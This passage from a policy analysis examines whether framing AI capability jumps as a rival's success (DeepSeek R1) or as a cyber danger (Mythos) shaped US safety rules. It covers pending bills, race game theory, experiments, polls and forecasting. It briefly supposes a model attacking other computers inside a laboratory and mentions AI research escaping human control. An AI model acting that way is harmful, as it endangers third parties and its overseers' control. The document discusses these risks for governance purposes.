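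The entries for Mythos include measures that officials took in response to its successors, because the government's worry about cyberattacks carried over from one model to the next. Bessent and Powell's description is inferred from the purpose of their meeting. Sacks spoke as an influential adviser and co-chair of the president's science and technology council, so his words were less official than Trump's remark about R1.

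### Safety policy in late 2026

The administration remained interested in testing after K3. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance presented them as proof that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump then set up a new body, described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In early December this body gave the leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

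That deadline comes from Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also think the administration was by then, in effect, approving advanced models before release. If they are right, American developers faced a stricter system in practice than the June order set out, but officials could drop or change that system without a vote in Congress.

#### Three proposals in Congress

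Members of Congress had been working on permanent rules for months. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Great American AI Act, proposed during that period, would have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress removed the override.

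Three proposals that went further were pending in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although Trump had asked a year earlier for a federal law that would.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
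| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards before a company uses or releases them |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

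The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a draft followed within about two weeks. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. Early testing matters because a model can cause damage inside a laboratory before any customer sees it, for example by attacking other computers. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

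The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, or the computing power and other resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models design their successors without meaningful human control. While most earlier American proposals dealt with finished models, this one would also regulate the pace of development, which conflicts directly with Sacks's view that the United States has to go faster because China will.

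Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get permission before releasing a model, in line with Hassett's comparison with medicines. Schiff had also sponsored the bill against distillation in July, so he wanted both to protect American companies from Chinese copying and to put them under stricter rules.

Trahan first wrote the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. That version applied only to companies that spend heavily on AI research. Obernolte's office said this would spare smaller innovators unnecessary paperwork. Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported that version, praised it for setting uniform standards in place of fifty different state ones. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

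Any of the three would have a positive sign if it became law, but all face obstacles. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other duties would start 18 months later, in mid-2028 even if Trump signed the bill in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The sponsors can reintroduce their proposals in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but the bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

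## Whether the framing determined the policy

After R1, American officials talked about China and placed no safety duties on American developers. After Mythos, they talked about cyberattacks, set up a voluntary review of new models and briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. This suggests that how officials interpreted each release shaped their response. But R1 and Mythos also differed in other ways, and American models released around the same time as R1 led to no safety duties either.

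### The causal claim

The claim to test is that, for a given level of ability, attributing a capability jump to a rival makes new safety duties less likely:

$$P(\text{new duty} \mid \text{ability, rival}) < P(\text{new duty} \mid \text{ability, home})$$

Suppose a California company had released R1 with the same scores, price and open weights. If the framing determined the policy, American developers would then have been more likely to face new duties.

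A weaker claim is that politicians used R1 to defend choices they had already made. If so, they would have given different speeches if a Californian company had released R1, but the legal duties on AI developers would have been the same. There is good evidence for this claim. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1, and a week later his AI adviser, David Sacks, cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to do so.

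The causal claim is much harder to test because nobody can observe how Western governments would have responded if a different company had released R1. The best available test is to compare the policy response to R1 with the response to American models of similar or greater ability.

### o1, o3 and gpt-oss

| Release | Country | President | Ability | Weights | New federal safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
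| o1, September 2024 | United States | Biden | Well above earlier models in mathematics | Closed | None |
| R1, January 2025 | China | Trump | Close to o1 | Open | None |
| o3, April 2025 | United States | Trump | Above o1 and R1 | Closed | None |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | United States | Trump | Above DeepSeek's models in hacking tests | Open | None |

OpenAI's o1 introduced the kind of ability that made R1 famous, but it did not start a new round of regulation. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's bill on advanced models, the month o1 was released. OpenAI's o3 did not lead to new federal requirements either.

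The causal claim implies that domestic advances should prompt more caution than a rival country's, so these cases count against it. They don't refute it, because new regulatory duties may have been so unlikely in 2025 that the developer's Chinese nationality could hardly make them less likely.

R1 led to bans on DeepSeek's products, a bill with prison sentences and new work for CAISI on foreign models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 didn't cause a competition shock, and no comparable measures followed them. Some of that difference is due to R1's low price and the fall in share prices. But the bans would make little sense if DeepSeek weren't Chinese, so R1's origin explains the measures against DeepSeek much better than it explains the absence of duties for OpenAI.

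### Four other explanations

#### The change of president

Trump's election is enough to explain the end of Biden's order. In December 2024, a month before R1, Axios (2024) expected Republicans to take a hands-off approach to regulation and concentrate on beating China.

Talk of a race was also common before R1, and not only among Republicans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence in November 2024. Abiri quotes Biden's farewell address, given five days before R1's release, in which he called for safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI. Biden kept reporting duties in force even though he believed in the race.

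The change of president cannot explain why Trump's own administration later came to treat the most advanced models as national security assets. ICAS, a Washington institute that studies relations with China, describes this shift.

The Trump administration wanted AI audits even as it continued to talk about winning the race. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump in September 2026 proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That month, his White House announced an accord in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord has no penalties, so it falls short of a duty.

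#### R1 only matched existing models

A government that had accepted o1 had little reason to fear the same abilities in R1. This is a good argument against emergency tests for catastrophic risks, because R1 showed few signs of dangerous ability. It is a weaker argument against minimum standards for safeguards, because R1's safeguards were unusually poor and anyone could remove them.

If this were the whole explanation, though, officials should have become more cautious when o3 surpassed o1, but they didn't impose new duties.

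#### Industry pressure

Technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation long before R1. Abiri cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which contained a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2023 a trade group told senators that too much regulation of AI would give "authoritarian nations" an advantage.

Industry pressure is difficult to separate from framing, because companies apply pressure partly by talking about China. R1 gave companies a useful argument, but they could lobby without it, and using it didn't guarantee success. Google asked for relief from state laws without mentioning DeepSeek, and the Senate rejected the moratorium on those laws despite warnings about China.

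#### Mythos had a different kind of ability

Mythos found flaws in every major operating system. Bank executives can see immediately why that is dangerous, but they would need an explanation of why a cheap model that solves competition mathematics might be dangerous too.

Consider two simple rules for predicting when officials add safety measures:

- **Origin:** they act after a home-grown jump but not after a rival's. This is right about R1, Kimi K3 and Mythos but wrong about o1 and o3.
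- **Danger:** they act when a model is obviously good at attacking computers. This is right about all five.

The danger rule fits better, but Mythos is the only one of the five models that prompted safety measures, so other rules fit too. For example, officials may act only if a model is both dangerous and American. A Chinese model with Mythos's hacking skill would help show whether origin matters. If it does, officials would respond mainly with bans and chip controls. If only danger matters, they would be about as interested in testing American models as they were after Mythos. K3 can't settle the question because it was not known for hacking.

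### Why a close rival might reduce safety

The causal claim would be more plausible with a mechanism, and game theory offers one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

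A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can be as safe as it likes up to the point where these are equal:

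$$s - \Delta = s(1-e) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

If the gap is larger than the enmity, *e*, the leader chooses complete safety. With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the follower narrows the gap to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%, even though the technology is no more dangerous than before.

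R1 showed American companies that their lead was smaller than many of them had thought, which in this model gives them a reason to cut corners.

#### Knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows how able anyone is. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Range of ability | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
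|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When ability varies more widely, skill affects the result more and cutting corners affects it less. In the first row, each extra piece of knowledge increases the danger. In the second, it is safer for both teams to know everything than for each to know only about itself.

More recent work complicates the case for secrecy. Gan reports a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which hidden abilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. A company that cannot see what its rival is doing may find it hard to trust an agreement to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues studied a single race, whereas Fudenberg and Koh asked whether companies can sustain restraint over time.

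#### From companies to governments

*Racing to the Precipice* models teams that choose their own safety levels, with no government involved, whereas the claim that framing determined policy is about whether officials impose duties. The paper also assumes a single race with one winner, but OpenAI and DeepSeek both kept releasing models after R1.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, adds that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI has so many uses outside weapons. But she also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of arms races and patent competition. In that model too, closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous, so the result doesn't depend on Armstrong and colleagues' exact assumptions.

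If companies cut corners because they are racing, a government has a reason to impose the same duties on all of them. In Gan's model, three laboratories race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on their computing power for research extends the race to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, since the 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also finds that one laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule.

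Probably the best theoretical reason to believe that the framing determined the policy is that a rule made in Washington could slow OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, but not DeepSeek. If officials think the race is mainly between American companies, Gan's argument gives them a reason to regulate. If they think the pressure comes from China, a domestic rule looks more like one laboratory slowing down alone.

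#### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how 338 participants, playing in pairs, behaved in such a race. In each round a player chose a safe move, which advanced one step, or an unsafe one, which advanced one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe moves also increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

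The researchers had expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk to matter, but neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that players chose the unsafe move more often after an opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest version of the analysis. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead.

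The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on them. The result about position is also an imperfect fit for R1, because players who were ahead tended to be more careful and the United States was still ahead in January 2025. The experiment supports the causal claim only if politicians acted as though the country was already behind.

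### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri applies similar reasoning to governments. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. When one government relaxes its rules because it fears another, the other has a reason to do the same, and both end up with more dangerous AI.

He finds some evidence of this in China. A 2023 draft of the country's rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before offering a service. The government dropped that requirement from the final version but kept security assessments and strict content controls. There is similar evidence from an earlier period. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a time of ambitious goals, heavy investment and minimal regulation, after Beijing announced that it wanted to lead the world in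 AI by 2030.

But China added many rules after 2020 while still trying to catch up with the United States, so rivalry did not produce a steady decline in regulation. Abiri acknowledges that he has to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts, because its internal discussions are secret. The government may have dropped licensing simply because it would have been impractical.

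Abiri's case against the Regulation Sacrifice relies heavily on the observation that leads in AI don't last. The best reply is that this may change if AI begins to speed up its own development. A lead of a few months could then become permanent, and a small delay would matter enormously.

Rendall and colleagues take that possibility seriously but still oppose racing. They argue that the United States might lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that whoever wins might lose control of the AI. They also doubt that China is yet determined to build superintelligence first. If they are right about China, American officials who cut safety rules to stay ahead could provoke China into racing.

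Rivalry can also be an argument for regulation. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a conservative case for AI rules, argues that China can force its citizens to adopt AI but America has to persuade them. It cites research in which three in four people said they would trust AI more if there were assurances such as adequate regulation. On this view, safety rules help America win. What officials conclude from a rival's success therefore depends on whether they think rules slow a country down.

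### Survey experiments

A survey experiment could test part of the causal claim directly. Researchers would describe the same new model to all respondents, tell a random half that it was American and the other half that it was Chinese, and then ask whether American developers should face new safety duties. To detect a fall in support from 70% to 65%, they would need about 1,400 respondents in each half. No published experiment appears to have done this.

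The closest evidence is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2018 survey of Americans. All respondents read that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. All respondents then gave their views on two policies: investing more in military AI, and cooperating with China to avoid the dangers of a race.

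An article urging the United States to stay ahead of China had little effect on either answer, but one warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The people who saw no article had also read about the arms race, so the experiment can't show how much the idea of a race had already affected everyone. It also didn't measure views on duties for companies.

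In a pilot study of 199 Americans for *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu varied where a technology came from and asked whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. Higher scores meant more encouragement. For the most advanced technologies, the average was 3.5 if the technology was American, 2.9 if it came from a friendly country and 2.6 if it came from a competitor.

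The sample is small, but the result fits the bans on DeepSeek, since people were less willing to encourage a rival's product. The result doesn't show whether they would also want fewer rules for American companies.

### Polls after R1

R1 worried many Americans. Issues & Insights (2025) reported a poll of 1,478 adults, taken two days after the fall in share prices, in which most people feared losing the lead in AI and wanted the government to invest more. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by an advocacy group, surveyed 2,076 registered voters in mid-February. Of these, 47% saw China's progress in AI as a threat to national security, 30% saw it as a threat to the economy, and 23% were not concerned. Most (73%) supported limits on chip sales to China.

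The concern lasted into the spring. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND concluded that the worry came from people's general view of China rather than from AI itself.

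Safety rules remained popular after R1. In June 2024, seven months before its release, TIME published a poll of 1,040 Americans in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over a race to be first. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. The questions differ too much to show that support rose, but it clearly didn't collapse.

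Support for stricter AI rules also held up when pollsters mentioned possible drawbacks. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports two surveys by the polling company Change Research. In March 2025, most of the 2,299 registered voters surveyed wanted to slow China's progress, but a majority still preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

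Rivalry can even be part of the case for rules. In a January 2025 poll by AIPI, an organisation that favours stronger AI policy, supporters' main argument for cybersecurity requirements was the threat from adversaries like China. Respondents favoured the requirements by 64% to 15%, with almost identical support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Many of these polls came from groups with a position on AI, and people may care less about the trade-off in everyday life than when a pollster describes it. But the results are consistent enough to rule out the idea that R1 frightened voters into opposing safety rules and politicians followed them. If R1's origin did make duties less likely, it must have been mainly through officials, advisers and companies.

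*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who considered AI a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while political ideology made no clear difference. The study did not randomise how people saw AI, so the direction of causation is uncertain. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in the leading countries will give up safety rules to win the AI race.

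### What this means for forecasts

If the origin of a capability jump affects how governments respond, some jumps may make them less cautious. Forecasters sometimes assume that each jump will make governments more cautious, so they could get the direction of the change wrong as well as its size.

In an invented example, each home-grown jump adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a safety law, and each jump by a rival subtracts 3. If rivals are responsible for a share *q* of all jumps, the average effect of a jump is

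$$5(1-q) - 3q = 5 - 8q$$

This is zero at *q* = 0.625. If rivals produce more than five in every eight jumps, rapid progress makes a safety law less likely.

A forecaster might try to measure all this with a single score for the strength of each government's response. Such a score would count a new safety duty and the repeal of an old one as equally strong responses. In the example, the average size of the effect, ignoring its direction, is 5(1 − *q*) + 3*q*, or 5 − 2*q*:

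| Share of jumps from rivals | Average effect on the chance of a law | Average size, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +3.4 points | 4.6 points |
| 50% | +1.0 | 4.0 |
| 62.5% | 0 | 3.75 |
| 80% | −1.4 | 3.4 |

The average effect changes from clearly positive to negative, but the strength score falls only from 4.6 to 3.4. A forecaster who looked at that score would see strong government responses to every jump and could easily mistake them for growing caution.

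R1 would score highly because it led to many bans, bills and speeches, although none of them gave American developers a new safety duty. It would be better to give separate scores for duties on a government's own developers, promotion of its own industry, and restrictions on rivals.

The figures of 5 and 3 are only illustrative, and the real effect probably varies much more from one home-grown jump to the next. o1 and o3 had no visible effect on safety duties, while Mythos had a large one. If four home-grown jumps in five do nothing and the fifth adds 25 points, the average is still 5, but a forecaster who expects steady progress towards a law will be wrong almost every time. When the next jump comes, forecasters would do better to ask first whether the model can do something officials already fear, and then which country it comes from.
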